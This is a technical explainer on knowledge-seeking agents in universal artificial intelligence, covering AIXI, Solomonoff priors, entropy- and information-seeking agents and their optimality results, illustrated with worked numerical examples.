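# Universal knowledge-seeking agents: what an agent driven only by curiosity would do

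## Agents, universal priors and why reward-seekers explore too little

A knowledge-seeking agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker whose only aim is to find out which world it is in. It has no task and receives no rewards. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau introduced the idea in 2011, and two years later he, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter extended it to worlds that involve chance. The model belongs to universal artificial intelligence, a branch of theory about how an agent should act if it assumes almost nothing about its surroundings and has unlimited computing power. The theory's standard agent is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000 and which pursues rewards. Knowledge-seeking agents learn and plan as AIXI does and differ only in what counts as success. AIXI can stop exploring for good while something better is within reach, a weakness that makes curiosity interesting.

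### Actions, percepts and value

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent and its environment as two machines that take turns. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ. For a reward-seeker, the percept consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The sequence so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on, is the history. A policy specifies the next action for every possible history. An environment specifies the probability of each percept, given the history and the next action. The percept may depend on the whole past, and some situations may never recur.

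The set-up assumes that the agent stands outside the world it acts on, and the work on knowledge-seeking keeps this assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops it in an extension of AIXI whose agents must predict their own actions as well as their percepts.

The value of a policy is the sum of the total rewards of every future it could lead to, each multiplied by that future's probability. The probability of a future is the product of the probabilities of its percepts, and later rewards usually count for less in the total. For example, if a lever gives a reward of 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin, three pulls have eight possible futures, each with probability 1/8. The expected total is 1.5, or 1/2 per step. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, divides by the total weight of the steps so that values always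 lie between 0 and 1, and the values below use his scale. The best policy can be found by working backwards from the last step, taking the maximum wherever the agent chooses and the average wherever the environment responds.

The horizon is how far ahead the sum runs. It can be a fixed end date. A discounted sum has no last step, but it has an effective horizon, which is the number of steps that hold all but a small share of the remaining weight. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the next 44 steps hold 99 per cent of the remaining weight, whatever the agent's age. If the weight of step t falls as 1/t², the effective horizon grows as the agent ages. By Leike's formula, it is about 99t steps for the same 99 per cent share, so an agent at step 10 looks about 990 steps ahead and an agent at step 1,000 looks about 99,000 steps ahead.

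### A prior over all programs

An agent that knew its environment could start planning at once. The theory assumes that it does not, and gives it starting beliefs over every environment that a computer program can produce. The recipe goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1964. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it coin tosses. A particular program of 3 bits comes up with probability 1/8, one of 20 bits with a probability of about one in a million, and one of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). The probability that the machine's output begins with a string x is then

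M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Short programs contribute most, so simple explanations start with an advantage. To use the idea for an agent, let the program read actions and print percepts. The same sum becomes the universal mixture, written ξ:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p that print e₁…eₜ when they read a₁…aₜ.

Another way to construct ξ is to average the predictions of all environments ν, giving each the weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes ν (its Kolmogorov complexity). These weights are the universal prior. The two constructions are equivalent, as Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, though they need not produce the same numbers.

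No computer can finish this sum, but it can approximate it from below. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) sketches a method that runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total each time a program p finishes printing x. The total approaches M(x), but we can't tell how far below M(x) it still is.

A made-up example shows how experience shifts the weights. A box has a red button, a blue button and a lamp, and the agent's percept is "on" or "off". In environment A, neither button lights the lamp. In B, only the red button does. In C, the blue button always lights it, and the red button lights it with probability 1/2. Suppose A's program is 1 bit long and B's and C's are 2 bits each, which gives weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The agent presses red and the lamp comes on.

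| Environment | Weight before | Chance of "on" after red | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/3 |

The products add up to 3/8, the probability the mixture gave to "on" beforehand. Dividing each product by 3/8 gives the new weights. This is Bayes' rule. In *AIXIjs*, a web introduction to these agents, Aslanides writes it as replacing w(ν) with w(ν)·ν(e)/ξ(e).

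Entropy is the average surprise in a probability distribution, −Σ p log₂ p, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The weights in the table had an entropy of 1.5 bits before the press and have 0.92 bits after it. From here on, information gain means the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new weights from the old, Σ w_new log₂(w_new/w_old), which is 1.08 bits here. Leike uses the same name for the drop in entropy, which is 0.58 bits here. The two definitions can give different values for a single percept, but their averages over the possible percepts are equal. A press of the red button has an expected information gain of 0.70 bits under either definition.

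The lamp's entropy before the press was 0.95 bits, a quarter of a bit more than the agent could expect to learn. The extra quarter bit comes from the coin toss in C, which is unpredictable and gives no information about which environment is the true one. Entropy-seeking agents count it as gain, but information-seeking agents do not.

### Programs that fall silent

Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. Because of them, the probabilities of all possible next symbols can add up to less than one. A probability assignment with such a shortfall is called a semimeasure. In their paper on bad priors, Leike and Hutter note that the missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the environment ends or as the chance that the agent dies, and that their results don't depend on which interpretation is chosen.

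Solomonoff's normalisation removes the shortfall by dividing each symbol's probability by the total. If the mixture gives 0.3 to the symbol 0 and 0.1 to the symbol 1, with 0.6 missing, the normalised probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. This does not make predictions worse, because the normalised probabilities are never lower than the raw ones.

Normalising the probabilities can change which action an entropy-seeking agent chooses. In their computability paper, Leike and Hutter construct two equally likely worlds with two actions, α and β. After α, the first world sends a 0 and the second a 1, each with probability 0.1, and otherwise the world stops sending percepts. After β, both worlds send a 0 with probability 0.5, so only α can provide evidence about which world the agent is in. The raw formula still gives α a score of 0.43 bits and β a score of 0.5, because it counts the chance that no percept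 follows β as uncertainty about the percept. An agent that maximises the raw score therefore picks β and learns nothing. With normalised probabilities, α scores 1 bit and β scores zero.

### What the mixture learns

Prediction with the universal prior is called Solomonoff induction, and it comes with a strong guarantee about how many mistakes it makes. Suppose that a 20-bit program generates a sequence of zeros and ones, and that someone always bets on the symbol to which M gives more weight. Every wrong bet eliminates programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The true program starts with a weight of 2^(−20) and is never eliminated, so the remaining weight can halve at most 20 times, and the bettor can make at most 20 mistakes. If the sequence is partly random, even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would make some number of mistakes, E. Solomonoff induction then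 makes about E plus a term of the order of √E.

Part of this carries over to an agent that acts. Whatever policy the agent follows, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value, which Leike calls on-policy value convergence. But its predictions about actions it does not take can stay wrong. In the box example, B can be split into two equally weighted environments that agree about the red button but differ on whether the blue button lights the lamp. If the agent presses red forever, both environments will predict every percept correctly, so their relative weight will never change, and a wrong belief about blue can survive any amount of experience with red. A passive forecaster does not have this problem because it receives the same data whatever it predicts, whereas an agent's actions determine which data it gets.

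### AIXI and its last exploration

AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the universal mixture. At each step it weights every possible future up to its horizon using the programs that still fit the history, then takes the first action of the best plan. In 2003 Hutter wrote that there were strong arguments that AIXI was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. It tries an unfamiliar action when it expects more reward from doing so than from carrying on as before, including any reward that better information would later bring.

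*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for judging whether an agent explores enough. Both concern the gap between the best value attainable from the present history and the value of the agent's own policy. Strong asymptotic optimality requires this gap to shrink to zero in every environment of the class. For machines with two fixed-payout levers, an agent meets this standard if it tries each lever once and then always pulls the better one. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only the average gap over all steps so far to shrink to zero. An agent that knows the better lever but pulls the worse one at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops making mistakes, but it makes only 100 of them in the first 10,000 steps. Under ordinary geometric discounting, it meets the weak standard.

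The strong standard is hard to reach because it forces an agent to give up searching. Lattimore and Hutter imagine a world in which the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives none. A strongly optimal policy must at some point stop making long runs of "down", since each such run loses a fixed share of the value. A second world is identical except that a long enough run of "down" after that point makes a reward of 1 permanently available. The policy never makes that run, so it misses the higher reward. Their proof covers only deterministic policies, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, have since built an agent that reaches the strong standard with a bounded horizon.

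Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets at least the weak standard, but Orseau showed in 2010 that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior does. *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (Orseau, 2013) contains a later version of the theorem, for which Leike gives a short proof.

In a world μ with two actions, action β gives a reward of 1/2 every time, and action α sends the agent down a corridor without rewards. The corridor is longer the later the agent enters it. If the agent enters at step t, the corridor uses up all but 1/t of the remaining discount weight, so the trip is worth at most 1/t. If AIXI kept making such trips forever, its estimate of its own policy's value at the start of a trip would have to approach zero over time, because that estimate converges to the true value.

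But the estimate cannot sink towards zero. The world μ began with some prior weight, say 1/1000, and that weight cannot have fallen, because μ is deterministic and its predictions have all come true. Staying with β is worth 1/2 in μ, and so at least 1/2000 in the mixture. AIXI by definition chooses a plan with the highest value available, so the estimate is always at least 1/2000. The trips therefore end, and after some step AIXI presses β forever.

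The second half of the argument uses a world that matches μ until that step and then changes so that α becomes the better choice. AIXI has the same history in both worlds, so it takes the same actions. It never presses α again and never receives a percept that would reveal the change. Its shortfall is exactly 1/2 at every later step, so it fails the weak standard as well as the strong one. Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect. Leike gives an example that shows how much exploration an agent would need to avoid it. A hidden path might open at any step, so the agent must explore infinitely many times, each time for an entire effective horizon.

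AIXI's limited exploration is a fault only if asymptotic optimality is the right standard. Judged by its own prior, AIXI makes no mistake, since it stops exploring only when the expected payoff of exploring further is too small. The standard also has problems. Lattimore and Hutter concede that an agent which walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because no policy does better from there. John Aslanides's thesis *AIXIjs* (2017) advises caution about the standard because, where there are traps, only an agent that explores recklessly enough to end up in one can satisfy it. These objections are fair, but they don't change the mathematical result that AIXI can hold a false belief forever, and that which false beliefs it is liable to hold depends on the prior.

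### How a prior can freeze an agent

The choice of universal machine hardly matters for pure prediction, because a different machine changes the bound on mistakes only by a constant. Leike and Hutter proved in their paper on bad priors that AIXI has no such guarantee. For any computable policy, however bad, their main construction gives a universal prior, called the dogmatic prior, under which AIXI keeps following that policy.

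The construction adds a "hell" environment that sends percepts exactly as the ordinary mixture ξ would while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, for a small ε. The result is still a universal prior because every computable environment keeps a positive weight. With ε = 0.01, the hell environment has about 99 per cent of the total weight, so the expected value of any deviation is at most 0.0099, even if every other environment gave the maximum reward. Whenever the expected value of the chosen policy is above 0.01, following it is the only optimal action.

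Experience can't correct this prior, because the hell environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions as long as AIXI follows the chosen policy. AIXI could tell them apart only by deviating, and the prior makes deviating look disastrous. If the policy is "do nothing" and doing nothing earns a reward of 0.02, AIXI does nothing, even though another action might earn 1. It deviates only if the rewards it expects from obeying fall close to zero, because it then has little to lose.

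A second construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. When the agent has two actions, the machine puts m random bits in front of every program and uses one bit at each step to decide whether to swap the agent's action for the other one. Averaged over all the swaps, the agent expects the same results from every action, so every policy is optimal.

Leike and Hutter themselves call the machine behind the indifference prior unnatural, because it has no program of m bits or fewer and one would have to rebuild it for a longer lifetime. The dogmatic prior also looks contrived, since somebody has to write the favoured policy into it. But nobody has found an agreed criterion for a natural universal machine that would exclude these cases. Orseau's result is in one respect more troubling, because it holds for every prior that gives all computable environments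 some weight. As a remedy, Leike and Hutter suggest adding an exploration component similar to that of the knowledge-seeking agents.

### Doing without a teacher

AIXI also depends on whoever supplies its rewards. Hutter splits the percept into observation and reward because humans will eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. A reward-seeker therefore needs a teacher, or a substitute for one, to keep scoring what it does. In 2011, Orseau proposed an agent that needs neither.

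Formally, the change is small. Aslanides describes it as replacing the reward with a general utility function. If the utility equals the reward, the agent is an ordinary reward-seeker. A knowledge-seeking agent instead computes its utility from its own predictions, using only the prior and the history. An entropy-seeking agent's utility depends on how improbable a percept was, and an information-seeking agent's on how far the percept moved the weights. Exploring no longer conflicts with collecting rewards, because a knowledge-seeking agent only explores. The information-seeking agent eventually learns to predict even the results of actions it does not take.

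## The entropy-seeking agent in a deterministic world

The first knowledge-seeking agent works only in deterministic worlds. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) places it "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". It predicts as Solomonoff induction does and plans as AIXI does. The journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (Orseau, 2014), keeps the model and its central claim that the agent explores its entire world optimally. The meaning of that claim depends on how the agent scores an experiment and how far ahead it looks.

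### Learning by elimination

A deterministic environment sends exactly one percept for each history and action. Every percept therefore divides the environments that the agent still considers possible into those that predicted it and those that did not, and the agent can discard the ones that did not. Write ρ(h) for the total prior weight of the environments that predicted every percept in the history h. It starts at 1 and can only fall. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give the agent the utility

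u(h) = −ρ(h),

so the agent does better the less weight survives. An environment with a weight of 1/2 counts for as much as 500 environments with a weight of 1/1000 each.

The box with the lamp shows why this is learning. We can replace environment C, in which the red button worked by chance, with an environment D of the same weight, 1/4, in which only the blue button lights the lamp. The agent presses red and the lamp stays off. This rules out B, in which red lights the lamp, and leaves A and D with a combined weight of 3/4. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by 1 or 0 and then rescales, so A goes from 1/2 to 2/3 and D from 1/4 to 1/3. A is still twice as likely as D, so the agent has learned only that the world is not B, which is what the fall in ρ(h) measures.

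Every surviving weight grows by the same factor, 1/ρ(h), which is 4/3 here. The information gain is therefore −log₂ ρ(h), which here is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. This is also the utility of the agent's other variant. So in a deterministic world, an agent that seeks improbable percepts and one that seeks information have the same utility, provided both use the logarithm. This does not hold in a noisy world, because a random percept can be improbable without refuting anything.

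The true environment never makes a wrong prediction, so it always keeps its weight. If its program is 20 bits long, ρ(h) can't fall below 2^(−20), and the agent's surprises can total at most 20 bits over its whole life. The same reasoning limits a Solomonoff bettor to 20 mistakes. If ρ(h) has fallen to 2^(−30), every program shorter than 30 bits has made a wrong prediction, since any one of them would alone have more weight than that. This explains Ring and Orseau's remark that, under the universal prior, the agent tries to maximise the Kolmogorov complexity of its knowledge about the environment. To do so, it looks for the parts of the world that no short program can explain.

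### Two ways to score an experiment

Before acting, the agent doesn't know which percept will come, so it averages utility over the possible ones. In a deterministic world, its only uncertainty is about which environment is the true one. If environments with a share p of the remaining weight predict a given percept, that percept has probability p, and a share p of the weight remains if it arrives. The average of −ρ is therefore −Σ p², and the average of −log₂ ρ is −Σ p log₂ p, the Shannon entropy of the percept. These averages give Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA their names. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe both as agents with "an intrinsic desire for surprise".

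Suppose four environments remain, each with a weight of 1/4, and the agent can choose among several tests.

| Test | Environments left | Square-KSA | Shannon-KSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 4 | −1 | 0 bits |
| Three to one | 3 with probability 3/4, 1 with probability 1/4 | −0.625 | 0.811 bits |
| Even split | 2 | −0.5 | 1 bit |
| Full separation | 1 | −0.25 | 2 bits |

The three-to-one test scores −(3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4) = −0.625. It has a one-in-four chance of identifying the true world at once, but otherwise it removes only one candidate, and both variants prefer the even split. Past eliminations don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every Square score by the same factor and add the same number of bits to every Shannon score.

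Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA can disagree when the tests have different numbers of possible results. Suppose ten equally likely environments remain. One test splits them five and five. Another has four possible results. Seven environments produce the first result and one environment produces each of the others, so the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Square-KSA scores the tests −0.5 and −0.52 and chooses the even split, while Shannon-KSA scores them 1 bit and 1.357 bits and chooses the uneven one.

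Each agent chooses correctly for its own aim. Square-KSA aims to leave few candidates, so it prefers the even split, which always leaves 5 environments, to the uneven test, which leaves 5.2 on average. Shannon-KSA aims to reduce the number of halvings, or bits, still needed to identify the true environment. The even split leaves 2.32 bits, while the uneven test leaves 1.97 on average because it identifies the true environment three times in ten.

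With the logarithm, successive gains add up, so one bit now and one bit later make two bits. But the logarithm has no upper limit, so Shannon-KSA can favor a small chance of a very large gain. Suppose the agent expects a machine to stay blank with probability 0.99 and otherwise to print a random 100-bit number. Switching it on has an expected value of 1.08 bits, slightly more than the 1 bit from an even split between two outcomes. Shannon-KSA would therefore choose the machine, though it would almost certainly see a blank. Square-KSA scores the machine −0.98 and chooses the even split.

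### Planning for a distant step

The agent that Ring and Orseau define ignores how much it knows after the next percept, or after any percept before a target step. Only the utility at a fixed distance m ahead counts. The calculation runs backwards from there:

value of a history at the target step = u(h)

value of an earlier history = the value of the best action available there

value of action a after history h = Σ ρ(o | ha) × (value of the history once o has arrived), summed over all observations o

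AIXI alternates between maximum and average in the same way. What changes the behaviour is that the utility comes only at the end.

Suppose each of the four environments contains a room with a dial and a door. The dial gives the same reading in three environments and a different one in the fourth, and reading it again adds nothing. Going through the door reveals nothing new, but it leads to an instrument that gives a different reading in each environment. An agent that looks one step ahead reads the dial, because that has a value of −0.625 and going through the door has a value of −1. An agent that judges plans by their value after two steps goes through the door, because it can then use the instrument and reach −0.25, while every plan that begins with the dial ends at −0.625.

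If the agent had added up its utility over both steps, the two plans would tie at −1.25, because the dial gives −0.625 twice and the door gives −1 and then −0.25. An agent that counts only the last step loses no utility by being ignorant before then, so it can take time to set up an experiment.

The distance m also limits what the agent can plan to reach. If the instrument stands at the end of a corridor 100 steps long and m is 10, no plan within the horizon reaches it, so the instrument adds nothing to the score of any action, however much it could reveal.

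### What the theorem guarantees

Orseau proved that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal "for a class of horizon functions". Leike and Hutter state the result for the class of all deterministic computable environments, where the value of the agent's policy converges to the best attainable value. This standard needs interpretation because a knowledge-seeking agent's utility depends on its own beliefs. Ring and Orseau describe a natural benchmark, an informed version of the agent that predicts percepts using the true environment but still scores histories by −ρ(h). It knows how every experiment will come out and picks the ones whose results refute the most. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agent to eventually behave like the informed one.

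A sketch for a simple kind of horizon shows why this is plausible, though it is not Orseau's own proof. Suppose the agent sets a target m steps away, follows its best plan until it gets there, and then sets the next target m steps further on. The weight ρ(h) never rises, and it can't fall below the weight of the true environment, so it must approach a limit. Once it is close to that limit, the next m percepts hardly reduce it. The fraction of the weight that remains after those percepts is exactly the probability the agent gave them. The agent must therefore have been almost certain of them in advance, so it expected almost no surprise from the plan it followed.

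But the agent chose that plan because no other had a higher expected surprise. So every m-step plan must have had almost no expected surprise, which means the agent was almost certain what each would show. It can't be almost certain of a wrong outcome, because the true environment always keeps at least its starting weight. If that weight was one in a million, the true outcome of any plan always has at least that probability, and a plan whose true outcome the agent thought unlikely would still have a fixed minimum of expected surprise. So the agent eventually predicts the outcome of every m-step plan correctly, including the plans it never carries out, and the informed version can't choose a better experiment.

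The sketch relies on the agent carrying out its plans, which a horizon that moves forward with every step can prevent. For example, suppose a sealed box contains a red or a blue ball, and an agent always looks two steps ahead. "Open, then wait" and "wait, then open" lead to the same knowledge at the target step, so they tie. Ring and Orseau in effect break ties alphabetically. If waiting comes first in the order of actions, the agent waits, the target moves forward one step, and the tie recurs. The agent never opens the box, although it could always gain one bit by doing so. A universal prior would break many such ties, because it includes worlds in which a second look into the box shows something new. The example still shows why a theorem like Orseau's needs a condition on the horizon.

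Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof for reward-seekers covers the same class of worlds, but it depends on the agent giving up reward every time it searches. A knowledge-seeking agent gives up nothing by searching, so the proof does not apply to it.

Even so, the theorem is weaker than the phrase "entirely explore" suggests. With a fixed horizon m of 10, the agent in the sketch could meet the standard without ever learning what is at the end of the 100-step corridor, because an informed agent with the same horizon would not value the trip either. Leike and Hutter let the horizon depend on the current time step. A horizon that grows over time would eventually cover the corridor, but the agent's curiosity cannot produce such a horizon, so it has to be set from outside.

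### What the agent would do

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau says that for a knowledge-seeking agent, "exploration is exploitation". He calls this a union of epistemic rationality (having accurate beliefs) and instrumental rationality (achieving one's aims). The union holds by construction, because the agent's only aim is to gain knowledge. The drawback is that it has no other aim for that knowledge to serve.

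In the earlier example, AIXI settles for action β, which gives a reward of 1/2 every time, and stops trying the corridor behind action α. An entropy-seeking agent already knows what β will bring, so β is worth almost nothing to it. It would choose α for even a small chance of something new, if the result falls within its horizon. It never settles for a known option as "good enough". As it ages, smaller and smaller uncertainties decide its choices, because it has no other goal.

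Orseau also told MIRI that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge. If it makes a screen show the number 7, it already knows that a 7 will appear, so it gains 0 bits from seeing it. He suspects that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function with this property, though he is not completely sure. The claim matters most where an agent can rewrite its own observations.

Valuing surprise over successful prediction matters for a similar reason. The entropy-seeking agent assigns no value to jumping into a trap where all observations are the same whatever it does. Orseau points out that an agent whose curiosity was defined as the wish to predict every possible future could make that jump, because its predictions would then be perfect. In the table's terms, the trap is a test with no split, and it scores −1 or 0 bits for as long as the agent stays there.

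He concedes that the 2011 agent has two faults. It may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever, so he restricts it to deterministic worlds. It may also spend too long on a single source of information, whereas he thinks the later information-seeking agent would sometimes leave such a source, even in a deterministic world. This second claim is harder to assess because he offers it as an impression. Nothing in −ρ(h) rewards variety, so if one source yields a new bit at every step and no other source yields more, the agent has no reason to move. It could stay with a source that has a million-bit program for about a million steps.

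The improvement more likely comes from the later agent also considering random environments than from the logarithm alone. As a run of irregular percepts grows longer, it looks to this agent more and more like noise, from which it can learn nothing, so other sources become more attractive. The logarithm by itself does not explain the improvement, because −log₂ ρ(h) equals the information gain when every environment under consideration is deterministic.

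### When the percepts may stop

All these scores assume that the probabilities of the next percept add up to 1, which need not hold under the universal prior. As a result, the raw formula favours β in Leike and Hutter's two-world example, even though β can't tell the worlds apart. The mixture gives each of the two percepts after α a probability of 0.05, so each contributes 0.05 × log₂ 20 = 0.216, for a total score of 0.432. The only percept possible after β has a probability of 0.5, because it might not come, so β scores 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5. Normalising the probabilities to add up to 1 gives α a score of 1 bit and β a score of 0.

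Leike and Hutter work through the example for the logarithmic utility only. The Square version also goes wrong without normalisation. α scores −(0.05² + 0.05²) = −0.005 and β scores −0.25, so the agent picks α. This looks like the right choice, but the agent makes it because α leads to silence more often, and silence contributes 0, the best possible score when every other score is negative. An action that was certain to end the percepts would score higher than any experiment. If we add 1 to the utility and use 1 − ρ(h), α scores 0.095 and β scores 0.25, so the agent picks β instead. Adding a constant to a utility function should not change any choice, and it doesn't once the probabilities add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter cite a related finding by Martin and colleagues, who studied suicidal behaviour in agents whose rewards are all negative.

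Normalising does not make the agent harder to approximate. Leike and Hutter show that the normalised prior remains limit computable, so a program can produce estimates that converge to it, though nobody can tell when they are close. For finite horizons, they prove the same about policies that come within any chosen margin ε of the best entropy-seeking value. Their method for an exactly optimal policy needs a machine that can tell which programs halt, and they expect that this can't be improved.

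Whether normalisation is the right fix depends on what the missing probability means. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong arguments that it tends to coincide with a chance of death, and they suggest it is just as natural to read it as ignorance, meaning that some programs stop producing predictions. On that reading it makes sense to exclude those programs, as normalisation roughly does. But if the missing probability does represent the agent's death, normalisation leaves a real risk out of the agent's predictions.

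In another example with the same four equally likely environments, Shannon-KSA can choose between two tests. One splits the environments evenly but has a 90% chance of ending the interaction, while the other splits them three to one and never ends it. The normalised scores are 1 bit and 0.811 bits, so Shannon-KSA chooses the dangerous test. Counting only the percepts that arrive, it can expect 0.1 bits from that test, about an eighth of what it would get from the safe one.

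## The information-seeking agent in a noisy world

In a deterministic world, an improbable percept always rules out some environments, so an agent that looks for surprises also learns. In a random world, surprises may teach it nothing, as when it keeps rolling a die it already knows to be fair. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) therefore made the agent seek information gain, which measures how far percepts move its beliefs. The agent considers every computable environment, including the random ones. They show that it does not mistake noise for information and that it learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. They also claim that it avoids inescapable traps, and they report toy experiments in which it behaves as expected.

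### Surprise without learning

Suppose the agent has an eight-sided die that is fair in every environment it considers possible. Each face has a probability of 1/8, so a roll has an entropy of 3 bits. When a face comes up, Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by 1/8 and then divides it by 1/8, so no weight changes. The information gain is therefore 0 bits on every roll.

Shannon-KSA values each roll of the die at 3 bits. In the earlier example with four equally likely environments, the test that separated them completely was worth 2 bits, and only the first time it was run. Shannon-KSA would therefore roll the die instead and never have a reason to stop. Square-KSA makes the same choice, because it scores the die at −0.125 and the test at −0.25. Orseau's detuned television has the same effect, and he told MIRI that one could well consider this a form of self-delusion.

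In a deterministic world, the length of the true environment's program limits the agent's total surprise. An eight-sided die in the room removes this limit, because even the true environment gives each result a probability of only 1/8, so the total surprise grows by 3 bits with every roll.

According to *AIXIjs*, a noise source has to be "sufficiently rich" to hold an entropy-seeking agent. But a less rich source can still keep the agent from running some useful tests. If we replace the die with a fair coin, a Shannon-KSA that looks one step ahead will leave the coin to carry out the 2-bit test. But it will never carry out a test worth less than 1 bit, such as one that splits the environments three to one (0.811 bits), because the coin is always worth 1 bit.

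Many real sources mix noise with information. Suppose a coin comes up heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent considers the two cases equally likely. Before the first toss, the agent gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If the agent already knew the bias, the entropy would still be 0.469 bits. The difference, 0.531 bits, is the information the agent expects to gain about the bias from the toss. If the toss comes up heads, the agent's probabilities for the two cases become 0.9 and 0.1, and it expects to learn less from the next toss.

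| Toss | Entropy of the result | Part that is noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Second | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.211 |
| Third (average) | 0.589 | 0.469 | 0.120 |
| In the long run | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

An entropy-seeking agent never loses all interest in the coin, because the flips remain noisy even after it has learned the bias. An information-seeking agent prefers the coin to the die from the start, but loses interest as the bias becomes clear. This happens quickly, since each head beyond the number of tails multiplies the odds of a bias toward heads by nine, so three extra heads make them 729 to 1.

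Noise also distorts an entropy-seeking agent's choice of instruments. Suppose the agent can either toss the coin or read a damaged meter that identifies the bias correctly 60 per cent of the time. At first both have an entropy of 1 bit, so Shannon-KSA has no preference, though the meter offers only 0.029 bits of information. After a first toss, the next toss has an entropy of 0.680 bits and the meter reading has 0.981. Shannon-KSA now prefers the meter because it is less reliable. An information-seeking agent expects 0.211 bits of information from the toss and 0.010 from the meter, so it tosses the coin again.

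### From information gain to mutual information

Leike and Leike and Hutter restate the definition by Orseau and colleagues as a value function, which we can derive from Bayes' rule in a few steps. Fix a policy, and let e stand for all the percepts from now until the horizon. Let w(ν) be the present weight of environment ν, ν(e) the probability of e in that environment, and ξ(e) its probability in the mixture. After e, the weight is

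w(ν | e) = w(ν) · ν(e)/ξ(e).

The information gain from e is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new weights from the old, Σ w(ν | e) log₂(w(ν | e)/w(ν)). By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm is ν(e)/ξ(e), so

gain from e = Σ w(ν | e) log₂(ν(e)/ξ(e)), summed over all environments ν.

The agent doesn't know which e will arrive, so it averages the gain over all of them with the probabilities ξ(e). Each ξ(e) cancels the one in the denominator of w(ν | e), which leaves

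value of the policy = Σ w(ν) × [Σ ν(e) log₂(ν(e)/ξ(e))], with the inner sum over all e.

The inner sum is the divergence of ν's predictions from the mixture's. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) explains that KL-KSA is named after this expression. The value is high when environments that the agent considers probable give predictions far from the average prediction. The agent therefore looks for experiments for which its hypotheses predict different results. They all give the same predictions for the fair die, so rolling it has no value.

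The same expression is the mutual information between the environment and the future percepts. Mutual information measures how much one uncertain quantity reveals about another. For two quantities x and y, it is the average of log₂(P(x, y)/(P(x)P(y))), which is zero if x and y are independent. Here the joint probability of ν and e is w(ν)ν(e), and their separate probabilities are w(ν) and ξ(e), so w(ν) cancels inside the logarithm and leaves the formula above.

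We can split the logarithm in two ways. One gives

value = entropy of the percepts − average entropy of the percepts once the environment is known.

The first term is Shannon-KSA's value and the second is the noise. The difference is 3 − 3 = 0 bits for the die and 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits for the first toss of the coin. In a deterministic environment, each policy leads to exactly one series of percepts, so the second term is zero. If all the environments in the class are deterministic, the information-seeking agent and Shannon-KSA therefore have the same value function.

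The other way of splitting it gives

value = entropy of the weights now − expected entropy of the weights at the horizon.

Suppose the biased coin comes up heads and then tails, so the weights move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 and back again. Measured as divergence, the two gains are 0.531 and 0.737 bits, though the agent ends with the beliefs it started with. Measured as a drop in entropy, they are 0.531 and −0.531 bits, which cancel out. The two measures have the same expected value, so the agent can't expect to gain information from beliefs that merely swing back and forth.

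*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), a comparison of several kinds of built-in motivation, writes the value directly as mutual information and traces knowledge-seeking back to work by Storck and colleagues in 1995. Its version scores a fixed sequence of actions, whereas Leike's formula scores a policy, which can react to what the agent finds. Suppose a signal shows which of two equally likely keys opens a box, and the box contains one further bit. A policy of using the key indicated by the signal yields an expected 2 bits. A fixed sequence yields only 1.5, because the key is chosen before the signal is seen and opens the box half the time.

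Information gain also handles programs that stop producing output better than entropy does. In Leike and Hutter's two-world example, the unnormalised entropy formula favours the uninformative action β. The unnormalised information formula gives α a value of 0.1 bits and β a value of 0, so the agent chooses correctly. Leike and Hutter normalise the mixture for both kinds of agent, and their result on limit computability also covers both.

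### How much there is to learn

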